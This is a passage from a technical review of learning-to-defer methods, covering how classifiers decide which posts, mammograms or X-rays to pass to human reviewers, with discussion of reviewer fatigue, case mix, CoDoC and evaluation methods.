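With the mirror-image specialist, the learned rule does 3 points worse than the classifier alone. It sends her 200 posts on which she is 15 points less accurate than the classifier, and leaves the classifier 200 on which she would be 30 points more accurate. The confidence rule gets the same result with either specialist because it sends each of them both types of post.

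The comparison in the generalist row favors the confidence rule, which uses 400 reviews while the learned rule uses 200. With 200 reviews each, both rules reach 89.8%. With the mirror-image specialist, the learned rule does worse even when the number of reviews is equal, since the confidence rule would still reach 86.3% with 200.

A confidence rule can do harm when the reviewer is weak. The weak moderator is less accurate than the classifier on every hard post, so the platform should have lowered the threshold below 0.65, but it left the threshold unchanged. The learned rule does less harm here only because it defers fewer posts.

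The learned rule is still worth having only if the first specialist works often enough. If the mirror-image specialist covers her absences, the learned rule does better than deferring on confidence alone only when the first specialist handles more than two thirds of the posts. If the generalist covers for her, she must handle more than 62.5%. Both figures assume that reviews are free and that the platform never adjusts the learned rule, even though the platform presumably knows who is on duty.

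### Rules that take the reviewer as an input

A platform that knows who is on duty could keep a separate deferral rule for each reviewer, but it would need a long record of each reviewer's decisions before their first shift. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) instead train a single rule with two inputs, the case and a description of the current reviewer. Their examples are a radiologist who fills in from a neighbouring hospital and one who has just joined the staff.

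The description comes from a context set, a small collection of cases with their correct answers and this reviewer's decisions. A doctor could supply it by making a few warm-up diagnoses on old images before her shift. The system then works in three steps:

1. A small network turns each item in the context set into a list of numbers.
2. The system averages these lists, giving more weight to items that resemble the new case.
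3. The deferral output combines this average with the new case and decides whether this reviewer should get it.

Developers train the system on the decisions of many reviewers, so it learns to predict a reviewer's later accuracy from a short record. It can do this for a new reviewer if she comes from the same population as the reviewers in the training data. A specialist with the opposite strengths would have a context set containing slang posts she got right and dialect posts she got wrong, so the rule could start sending her slang posts.

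Tailor and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers classifying small photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. Each reviewer was always right on certain classes (one for the photographs and lesions, five for the signs) and right with probability p on the others. They trained the adaptive system on ten reviewers, then tested it with five of those and five new ones, using context sets of 50 or 140 images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary learned rule on the population's average reviewer. The adaptive system was clearly more accurate at p = 0.1, where the reviewers differed most. Its lead shrank as p rose to 0.95 and the reviewers became nearly identical.

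The main experiments don't include a confidence rule, but the average-reviewer system probably comes close to one. If the reviewers' special classes are well spread, the average reviewer is about equally accurate on every class, so deferring to that reviewer amounts to thresholding the model's confidence. If this is right, context sets help when specialists rotate but add little when the reviewers are alike.

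One of the tests used three reviewers who were right on 1%, 80% and 95% of cases. The average-reviewer system deferred the same cases to all three, so it sent too many to the worst reviewer and too few to the best. Each reviewer's accuracy was the same on every type of case, so the test would not have needed a context set of varied cases. With accurate confidence scores, resetting the threshold for each reviewer would also have solved the problem.

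When a reviewer arrives without a context set, the system handles nearly 99% of the cases itself. This is safe only if the classifier is good enough to work almost alone, though Tailor and colleagues consider it safe because the system has no data on her. A hospital that had counted on a human reading a third of its images would lose nearly all of those readings until the newcomer had finished her warm-up cases. A second version of the method avoids this by starting from a model of the average reviewer and adjusting it with a little extra training on the context set. Without a context set, it treats her as average. In the tests, though, this version adapted less well.

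*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (ICLR 2026) addresses new reviewers whose strengths differ from those of everyone in the training population. Existing methods can fail on them, which the paper attributes to storing the reviewer's record with a fixed position for each class. Suppose every moderator in the training data was good at recognising threats and poor at recognising spam. A network can then learn to defer whenever the classifier's first choice is "threat", without using the record. It would then send the wrong posts to a new moderator with the opposite strengths.

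The proposed architecture makes decisions that don't depend on how the classes are numbered, so swapping "threat" and "spam" everywhere, in both the classifier's output and the reviewer's record, would not change the decision. Such a rule cannot learn that threats go to humans. It has to use relations that hold for any class, such as how often this reviewer has been right on the class the classifier predicts for the current item. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025), an earlier version of the work, reports relative improvements of up to 28% over previous methods with unseen reviewers, on images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours, though typical gains may be much smaller.

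Synthetic decisions can replace much of the training data from a population of reviewers. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* reports that deferral rules trained with them performed nearly as well as rules trained on complete real data, and that they also worked for unseen reviewers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of a trained deferral rule to find ambiguous cases, then sends each one to the most suitable reviewer based on a short assessment of all the reviewers. The model alone determines which cases are ambiguous, and the reviewers' records affect only who receives each case. When little data was available, this method matched or beat learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer reviewer labels. A new reviewer would need only the assessment, but the method doesn't yet handle reviewers whose accuracy changes afterward.

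A roster usually includes both new and returning reviewers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) corrects experts' numerical forecasts using a model of all the experts together and a model of each individual. Both models start with equal weight for a new expert, and the weight then shifts towards whichever has better predicted that person's errors. The system keeps the individual model while the expert is away. The same method would suit a deferral rule, though nobody seems to have compared it with a plain confidence threshold.

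### Reviewers who change during the day

One person's accuracy also varies. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in workshops. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Large declines were much rarer among the online annotators of CIFAR-10H. Only 18 of the 2,571 lost more than ten points of accuracy between their first and second hundred images, and half of those 18 had failed the attentiveness checks.

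Mou and colleagues prove that the optimal rule for free reviews keeps its form, with the reviewer's current accuracy in place of a fixed h(x). If she is equally accurate on all cases at any given moment, the threshold on the model's confidence rises and falls with her accuracy.

The simulated reviewers in their experiments are all of this kind. In the main experiment, each reviewer's accuracy over a sequence of 50 photographs follows that of a real annotator and doesn't depend on the photograph. The table compares ordinary learned deferral, which ignores time, with a network that processes the photographs in order. Except in the last column, the network is also given whether the reviewer's last observed answer was right. Figures are the whole system's accuracy, in per cent.

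| Course of the annotator's accuracy | Ignores time | Uses time and feedback | Uses time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly perfect, then a steep decline | 90.4 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| short collapse, then recovery | 91.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| early improvement, later a mild decline | 93.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

These gains of 0.9 to 3.3 points come from adjusting to changes in the reviewer's overall accuracy, since the simulated reviewers' accuracy did not depend on the photograph. Mou and colleagues did not test a confidence rule, but a moving threshold on accurate confidence scores should achieve about the same gains. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, which do depend on the photograph, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. With only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest of these could be due to chance.

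Almost all of the benefit came from training the network on the same decline in accuracy that it was later tested on. Hospitals rarely know in advance when a radiologist will tire. In one test of unexpected changes, the reviewer's accuracy dropped by a further 15 points for five photographs in a row. During the drop, the network's lead shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first annotator, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to 0.2 for the third. In another test, the sequence continued past the 50 positions in the training data. When the third annotator's accuracy was ten points lower than at the end of training, the network was 1.6 points behind the rule that ignores time.

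The chest X-ray experiment suggests that ordinary fatigue may often be too small to matter. Mou and colleagues took the pattern of a working week from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists and scaled it to the accuracies of individual radiologists, which were between 69.5% and 88.5%. The resulting changes in accuracy did not alter the deferral decisions. Adapting to the time of day helped only after the researchers exaggerated the changes until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. Adaptation can change a decision only when the reviewer goes from better than the classifier to worse, or the reverse. If she stays better on the deferred cases all day, a fixed rule is already right to send them to her.

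### Noticing that a reviewer has changed

A system that stops deferring to a tired radiologist no longer sees her answers, so it gets no evidence that she has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring an extra case to her to check whether she has.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) builds such exploration into a system that learns while it runs. The available reviewers and their accuracy may change over time, and after each case the system receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but with a small probability γ it picks at random among all the options. With two classes, one reviewer and γ = 0.06, it would randomly send 2% of the images to the reviewer, label 2% normal and label 2% suspicious. A hospital could accept the random reviews but hardly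 the random diagnoses, so it would have to explore only through extra reviews.

The system's guarantee limits its regret, meaning its errors and costs beyond those of the best fixed rule of its type, chosen with hindsight. Over T cases, expected regret grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), so the limit on average regret per case falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/3). Halving that limit takes eight times as many cases, or four times as many under a more favourable assumption about the scores. This may be too slow for a reviewer who stays a few weeks. The best fixed rule is also a weak standard when reviewers change over time, unless the inputs include something that reveals the change, such as the time of day.

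Confidence rules need occasional checks too, if they have to learn from experience how accurate the model is at each confidence level. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) proves this for language models that work with busy experts. An efficient algorithm must collect some expert answers even at confidence levels where the model's answer is good enough to keep, because otherwise it cannot rule out that the model is worse there than it seems. The required number grows with the logarithm of the number of cases, so it roughly doubles between a thousand cases and a million.

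### When the rule changes the reviewer

Radiologists may judge images differently when they get only the doubtful ones instead of reading every image. The experiments with real human decisions described earlier cannot show whether they do, because people made those decisions on unfiltered cases. The German screening simulation also reused readings from ordinary practice.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first measured how deferral changes the mix of cases. They tested the confidence rule, the two-estimate method and Mozannar and colleagues' jointly trained system on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When each system deferred about 10% of all images, the confidence rule deferred 48% of the collapsed lungs, the two-estimate method 46% and the joint system 38%. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, collapsed lungs made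 up 12% to 16% of the images the reviewer would see.

The mix of deferred cases can become much more one-sided when a class is rare in the training data. Pesenti and colleagues removed most galaxies of one type from the Galaxy Zoo training set. That type's share of the deferred images then rose from 53% to 91% under the confidence rule, from 51% to 90% under the joint system and from 46% to 67% under the two-estimate method. On hate speech, the share ended at about 90% under all three. Modelling the reviewer therefore does not reliably prevent a lopsided workload.

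The paper also reports a user study with 226 people recruited online. Each participant sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth" without being told whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of both types, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth ones, all drawn from the same two pools of images. Participants recognised a type less often when it made up most of their set. Those who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of them, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that saw mostly non-smooth ones.

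Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and 65% and 66% in the other two, yet the statistical test found no significant overall difference between the groups. The test gives equal weight to both types of galaxy. In the mostly smooth group, accuracy was 62% on smooth galaxies and 86% on the others, which average to 74%, about the same as in the balanced group. But nine tenths of the galaxies in that group were smooth, the type on which people did worse. A deferral system depends on accuracy over the cases it actually sends, so the ten-point drop in average accuracy is the relevant figure.

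Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times. In an exploratory analysis, people in the two lopsided groups who changed their answer after a long run of identical ones were more often wrong, but this did not happen in the balanced group. Research on visual search predicts the opposite error, since airport screeners and mammogram readers tend to miss rare targets. Experienced radiologists, who expect few cancers, may well behave more like those screeners than like the participants, who had no training beyond a few examples. In either case, the reviewer's accuracy depends on the mix of cases, and therefore on the deferral rule.

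Both kinds of rule lose accuracy when the reviewer does worse on a stream of only hard posts. Suppose the generalist moderator is right on 90% of hard posts in the normal stream but on only 80% when she sees nothing else. The confidence rule then reaches 90.8% accuracy instead of 94.8%, and the rule that defers only dialect posts reaches 87.8% instead of 89.8%. Under both rules, each review adds ten points less expected accuracy than estimated from the archive. A threshold calculated from the archive would therefore be ten points too high, and a learned rule would overestimate the gain from each review by ten points.

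The reviewer's judgement also depends on what the system tells her. According to Pesenti and colleagues, Elizabeth Bondi and co-authors found in 2022 that showing people the model's prediction on a deferred case anchored their judgement and affected their performance. Anchoring is a particular risk in deferral because the model is least reliable on deferred cases. The German scheme avoided it by hiding the network's output. Even then, a reviewer who knows that the model has deferred knows the case is probably difficult, so she may take more care or become less willing to trust an obvious answer.

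Deferral also affects fatigue. The reviewer gets fewer cases but loses the easy ones that gave her a rest. The galaxy study found no decline over 150 images, though Pesenti and colleagues had chosen that number to avoid tiring people. They also cite a 2023 experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones, so a harder workload is not always worse for the reviewer. Neither result shows how a reviewer would cope with a full day of difficult mammograms, and Mou and colleagues note that fatigue may affect hard cases more than easy ones. If so, the reviewer's accuracy would fall most where the classifier is least confident. That would weaken a confidence rule, because it defers those cases first.

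A system that adjusts to a reviewer's fatigue takes over more cases as she tires, so human oversight is weakest late in the day, when a fault in the classifier could go unnoticed. The system also needs a running record of her mistakes, which an employer could use to monitor her. Mou and colleagues recommend using such records only to decide when to defer and letting reviewers override the system.

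## How can one find out whether a given reviewer is worth modelling?

A hospital or platform can answer this with a small study before it builds any deferral model. It needs a trained classifier, some of the reviewer's decisions, and correct answers that come from someone else. The study has five steps:

1. Draw cases at random from the ordinary stream and let the reviewer decide all of them without seeing the classifier's answers.
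2. Sort the cases into bands by the classifier's confidence, and compare the reviewer's accuracy with the classifier's in each band.
3. Check that the reviewer's advantage shrinks as confidence rises. If it does, a confidence threshold puts the bands in the right order.
4. Within each band, look for kinds of case on which the reviewer is much more or much less accurate than on the rest of the band.
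5. Estimate how much accuracy a rule could gain by using these differences, and compare that with the cost of reviews and of collecting the decisions.

Records from a running deferral system cannot replace the random sample, because they leave out the reviewer's decisions on the cases that the classifier kept. The study can sample more heavily from the low-confidence bands, where the choice to defer is least clear, if it picks cases at random within each band and weights the bands by their true size. A reviewer may do worse when every case is doubtful, as the people sorting galaxies did on a lopsided mix, so one batch should match the mix of cases she would get after deferral starts.

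### How many decisions the study needs

If the reviewer's accuracy in a group of cases is p, estimating it to within e with 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

decisions. For an accuracy near 0.90 and a margin of 5 points, that is about 140 decisions per group. For an accuracy near 0.725, which the specialist moderator had on the uncertain posts, it is about 310. Only 40% of the posts were uncertain, so a plain random sample would need about 775 posts to include that many. The classifier's accuracy is cheaper to estimate because every labelled validation case counts towards it, whether or not the reviewer has seen it.

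A small sample is enough to detect a strong specialist. The moderator was right on 95% of dialect posts and 50% of slang posts, and with only 30 posts of each type, that difference of 45 points has a standard error of about 10 points. For a milder specialist, who is right on 95% and 85%, the platform would need about 140 posts of each type to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

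These figures assume someone has already named the kinds to compare, such as dialects for posts or breast density for mammograms. A study that tries 20 kinds will find about one "significant" difference by chance, even if the reviewer is equally accurate on all of them. It is safer to look for differences in half of the sample and test them on the other half.

Chance also inflates the estimated gain. The earlier bound on the gain is half the average distance between the reviewer's accuracy on a case and her average at the same confidence. Suppose she is right on 90% of every kind of case, and the study has 140 decisions per kind. The measured accuracies will differ from 90% by about 2 points on average, so the bound will be about 1 point even though there is no gain to be had.

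The most direct check is to train a simple deferral model on part of the sample and compare it with the confidence rule on the rest, at the same deferral rate. Only the cases on which the two rules disagree affect the result. Suppose each rule defers 300 of 1,000 held-out cases, and 240 of these are deferred by both. The comparison then depends on 120 cases, 60 that only the model defers and 60 that only the confidence rule defers. If the reviewer is right and the classifier wrong, or the reverse, on about 30% of these 120, the difference in accuracy between the rules has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points. A study of this size can detect a gain of 2 points but not half a point.

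### Whether the gain pays for the labels

Suppose the platform needs 2,000 of the specialist moderator's decisions for the study and for training. If an error costs 1, each decision costs 0.02, and having three other moderators determine the correct answer costs another 0.06. The whole set then costs as much as 160 errors.

Out of every 1,000 posts, the confidence rule sends her 200 slang posts that the classifier should keep. Each of these reviews lowers expected accuracy by 0.15 and has a cost of 0.02. A perfect model of her would save the equivalent of 34 errors per 1,000 posts and offset the cost of the labels after about 4,700 posts. If modelling her gained only 0.2 points, a typical gain in the comparisons on real data, offsetting that cost would take 80,000 posts. Both figures count only posts that arrive while she is on duty.

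### Learning which confidence bands to defer

Comparing the reviewer's and the model's accuracy in each confidence band is enough to build a rule that falls between deferral on confidence alone and learned deferral. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a rule, called CoDoC. It uses clinicians' past decisions to learn which scores from a diagnostic AI system mark cases where clinicians do better than the system. For a new patient, its only input is the score, so a hospital can add it to a commercial system that it cannot inspect or retrain.

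For each patient, CoDoC's training data contain the AI score z, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. CoDoC uses these to estimate how common each score is for every combination of opinion and diagnosis. It then computes the advantage of deferring at each score and defers wherever the advantage is positive.

The AI system reports disease when z is above a cut-off. There, deferring changes the result only if the clinician says "no disease", which removes a false alarm in a healthy patient but misses the disease in a sick one. If the hospital gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ, the advantage above the cut-off is

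(1 − λ) × P(score z and clinician says no | healthy) − λ × P(score z and clinician says no | sick).

Below the cut-off, deferring changes the decision only if the clinician says "disease", and the two terms swap places. Suppose that 0.8% of all healthy women and 3% of all women with cancer have a score in a narrow band above the cut-off and a clinician who would clear them. With equal weights, the advantage of deferring is 0.004 − 0.015 = −0.011, so the AI system keeps these cases. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.0072 − 0.003 = 0.0042, so CoDoC defers them.

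Leibig and colleagues had searched directly for the best pair of thresholds in the German screening data. When the data contain few cancers, many pairs do equally well and the search cannot distinguish between them. CoDoC avoids this by spreading each patient's score over neighbouring values, which produces smooth curves with definite crossing points. A validation set determines the amount of smoothing. The two methods gave nearly identical results with large tuning sets, but CoDoC did better on an American data set with only 26 cancers for tuning.

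CoDoC can defer cases in a middle band of confidence and leave the least confident ones to the classifier, which a single threshold cannot do. This suits a reviewer whose accuracy falls more steeply than the classifier's as confidence drops. But CoDoC treats all cases with the same score alike, so it could not separate the dialect posts from the slang posts.

### What CoDoC achieved

The table shows the percentage sensitivity and specificity of some of the breast-screening tests. In British double reading, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

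| Setting | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, deferring to one reader | 64.4 / 96.5 | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| UK, deferring to double reading | 68.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 |
| US, AI from another developer | 96.7 / 90.9 | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 |

The British test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. Combining CoDoC with double reading lowered human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% drop in false positives, though the specificities in the table imply about 21%.

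They also claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, with only 0.15 readings per woman. Specificity was higher (96.5% against 96.1%), but sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), so CoDoC with a single reader detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. They counted a loss of up to 5 points as "non-inferior" in their statistical tests, which a screening programme might not accept. The American result comes from a test set with only about 30 cancers, so a single missed cancer changes sensitivity by more than 3 points.

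The tuberculosis test of CoDoC used chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for tuning and half for testing. Three radiologists and five commercial AI systems had judged who needed a laboratory test. For three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the AI alone, without a significant loss of sensitivity. This required roughly one human reading for every three or four patients. CoDoC did not improve on the two most accurate systems.

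To find out why, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC directly on the test cases and allowed up to ten separate deferral bands. Even then, it hardly improved on the two strongest systems, so no rule based on those systems' scores alone could have helped much. A hospital can run the same check on its own sample, and if CoDoC gains nothing even when trained on the cases used to test it, a confidence rule is not worth installing.

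This check cannot rule out a gain from modelling the radiologist. Suppose an AI system is right on 90% of the images in a band and a radiologist on 85%, so a rule based only on the score would not defer there. If she is right on 97% of one half of the band and 73% of the other, a rule that can tell the halves apart should still send her the first half.

A further test used British readers whose decisions had not been part of the tuning data. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. Dvijotham and colleagues conclude that CoDoC needs no adjustment for each reader. But they compared each reader with CoDoC against the same reader alone, so the gains include the AI system's contribution. It remains unknown how much a model of each reader would have added.

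CoDoC also worked at an American screening centre that was new to the AI system, after tuning on 8,783 local cases. Compared with a single reader, it raised sensitivity by 6.9 points or specificity by 3.2 points, depending on the setting, and needed 55% fewer readings. All these results come from simulations on past cases. Google funded the work and employed most of the researchers.

### Choosing among reviewers with few labels

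When there are several reviewers, the system also has to choose who gets each deferred case. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* does this with little data by describing each reviewer only by her confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer for each correct class. The classifier decides a case if its conformal set, the set of plausible labels, contains only one label. For any other case, the method picks the reviewer who was most accurate on past cases where both the correct label and her answer are in the current case's set.

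For example, a skin image might show either a melanoma or a harmless mole. One doctor is right on 75% of all lesions but only 70% of past cases involving these two labels. Another is right on 60% of all lesions but 90% of those cases, so she gets the image. However, the score leaves out any case in which the doctor gave an answer other than these two labels, so often mistaking melanomas for some third condition doesn't lower a doctor's score.

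The method needed 140 assessment decisions per reviewer for skin lesions (20 for each of seven classes) and 800 for CIFAR-10H. Choosing the conformal method's settings took another 700 decisions per reviewer. The learned systems used 8,000 and 50,000 decisions per reviewer.

On the skin images, where the reviewers were artificial, the method reached 89.6%, 90.0% and 90.8% accuracy with three different networks, compared with 89.2%, 90.2% and 90.2% for the best learned system. It deferred 32% to 39% of the images, while that learned system deferred 7% to 15%. On CIFAR-10H, the best learned system deferred every photograph. The method deferred only about half to two thirds of them and was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points less accurate.

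The reported reduction of up to 91.3% in labels comes from CIFAR-10H, where the method uses 1,500 decisions per reviewer. A learned system starting from an untrained classifier would need 17,196, at the low end of the estimate, to do reliably better. With a pretrained classifier, the low end is 11,407 decisions and the reduction is 87%.

The paper calls the method "expert-agnostic" because a hospital can add or remove reviewers without retraining anything. This is true of the software, but each new reviewer still has to supply an assessment record, which the system uses to decide what to send her. The choice of conformal settings also depends on the team's accuracy, so a very different team may need different ones. A confidence rule depends much less on the reviewer, since her record can affect only the threshold.

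With a single reviewer, the method becomes a kind of confidence rule that defers whenever the classifier's output leaves more than one label plausible. It never checks whether the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on those labels. The method also assumes, as acknowledged in the paper, that a reviewer is equally skilled on all cases of a class, so it would not detect that a moderator recognises hate speech in one dialect but not in another.

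### Measuring the effect of deferral

Once a system is running, its owner can check whether deferral improves decisions. Palomba and colleagues treat this as a causal question, like asking what effect a drug has. The effect of deferring one case is the difference between the reviewer and the classifier on that case, which is also what Diff-01 learns to predict.

If the system stores the classifier's answers on deferred cases, the owner can average this effect over all of them. That average equals the rise in the whole system's accuracy divided by the deferral rate.

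On Galaxy Zoo, deferral did not clearly help. With the most accurate system, the estimated effect was 9.6 points when 10% of the galaxies were deferred and 6.8 points at 20%. The p-values were 0.036 and 0.047, but Palomba and colleagues ran 665 tests and therefore required a p-value below 0.000075. When the system deferred more than 30%, the estimates were negative. A test with about 200 deferred galaxies could easily miss a real benefit of several points, so the data are too weak to support their conclusion that deferral would not improve on full automation.

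The same calculation can show which kinds of case a reviewer helps with more. On the chest X-rays, deferral improved accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points per deferred image, while the effect for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant. This could reflect differences in the radiologists' accuracy, the classifier's, or both. However, a significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

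An outside auditor may be unable to see what the classifier would have answered on the deferred cases, for example because a company withholds those answers. The auditor can still use regression discontinuity, which compares cases on either side of the threshold for deferral. The reviewer decides the cases just past the threshold, and the classifier decides those just short of it. If the cases are otherwise alike, a jump in accuracy at the threshold estimates how much better the reviewer is than the classifier on borderline cases. Palomba and colleagues fit a line to the accuracies on each side and measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

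If reviews are free, this gap should be zero at the best threshold. If they cost c, it should equal c, and a larger gap means that the system should defer more. On the artificial data, the gap was −36 points when the classifier kept 20% of the cases and 48 points when it kept 60%. At 40% and 50%, the gap was not significantly different from zero, and the system was most accurate. On the real data, most of the gaps were too uncertain to interpret, partly because few cases lie close to any one threshold.

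The method also requires that both accuracies change smoothly at the threshold. Palomba and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if reviewers try harder on a case because the system deferred it. Neither estimate shows whether modelling the reviewer would help. A positive effect means that she is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases, but a different rule might still choose better cases to defer.

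### When reviews have to wait

So far, each review has carried a fixed penalty c. If reviewers have limited time, the penalty depends on what else they could be doing. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies the simplest limit, a fixed number of reviews, for two classes, calibrated scores and a perfect reviewer. If accuracy is the goal, the confidence rule is optimal here too, so the system should send the reviewer the cases with scores closest to 0.5 until it reaches the limit.

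The best cases to review can change if the owner judges the system by its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are truly positive with the share of positive cases it flags. The best cut-off for flagging a case is then half the highest achievable F1 score. If that score is 0.8, the cut-off is 0.4, so the most useful reviews are no longer centred on 0.5. Muric and Minton's main formula counts only correctly identified positives, so a system could maximise it by calling every case positive without a single review. They also mention counting all correct decisions, which avoids this problem.

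*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a queue, in which every deferred question waits until an expert is free. The system pays for each wrong answer it accepts, for each review, and for every round that a question waits. The best rule is still a confidence threshold, but it changes with the length of the queue and the time left:

threshold = 1 − (cost of one more deferral) / (cost of an error).

The penalty for one more deferral includes the review itself and all the extra waiting it causes. The table shows an invented example for the last question of the day. The penalty is 1 for an error, 0.02 for a review and 0.01 for each round of waiting, and the expert finishes a review in half the rounds.

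| Questions already waiting | Cost of one more deferral | Defer if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 19 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Deferring an extra question can do more harm earlier in the day, because it also delays the questions that the system defers later. The paper assumes that experts are always right. For a reviewer who is wrong on 5% of all questions, each threshold would be 0.05 lower.

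The system also has to keep collecting expert answers to learn how accurate the language model is at each confidence level. If it used plain averages, a few lucky answers could make it stop collecting them too early. The proposed algorithm instead uses an estimate from the low end of the plausible range, so it defers more at first. In a simulation with 50,000 medical questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts answered every deferred question before the next round, but was essential when they were slower.

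Learned deferral can use the same changing threshold, deferring a case when the reviewer's estimated advantage exceeds the current threshold for one more deferral. A longer queue can also make it more worthwhile to model a specialist, just as knowing the moderator's strengths helped more when she had time for fewer reviews.
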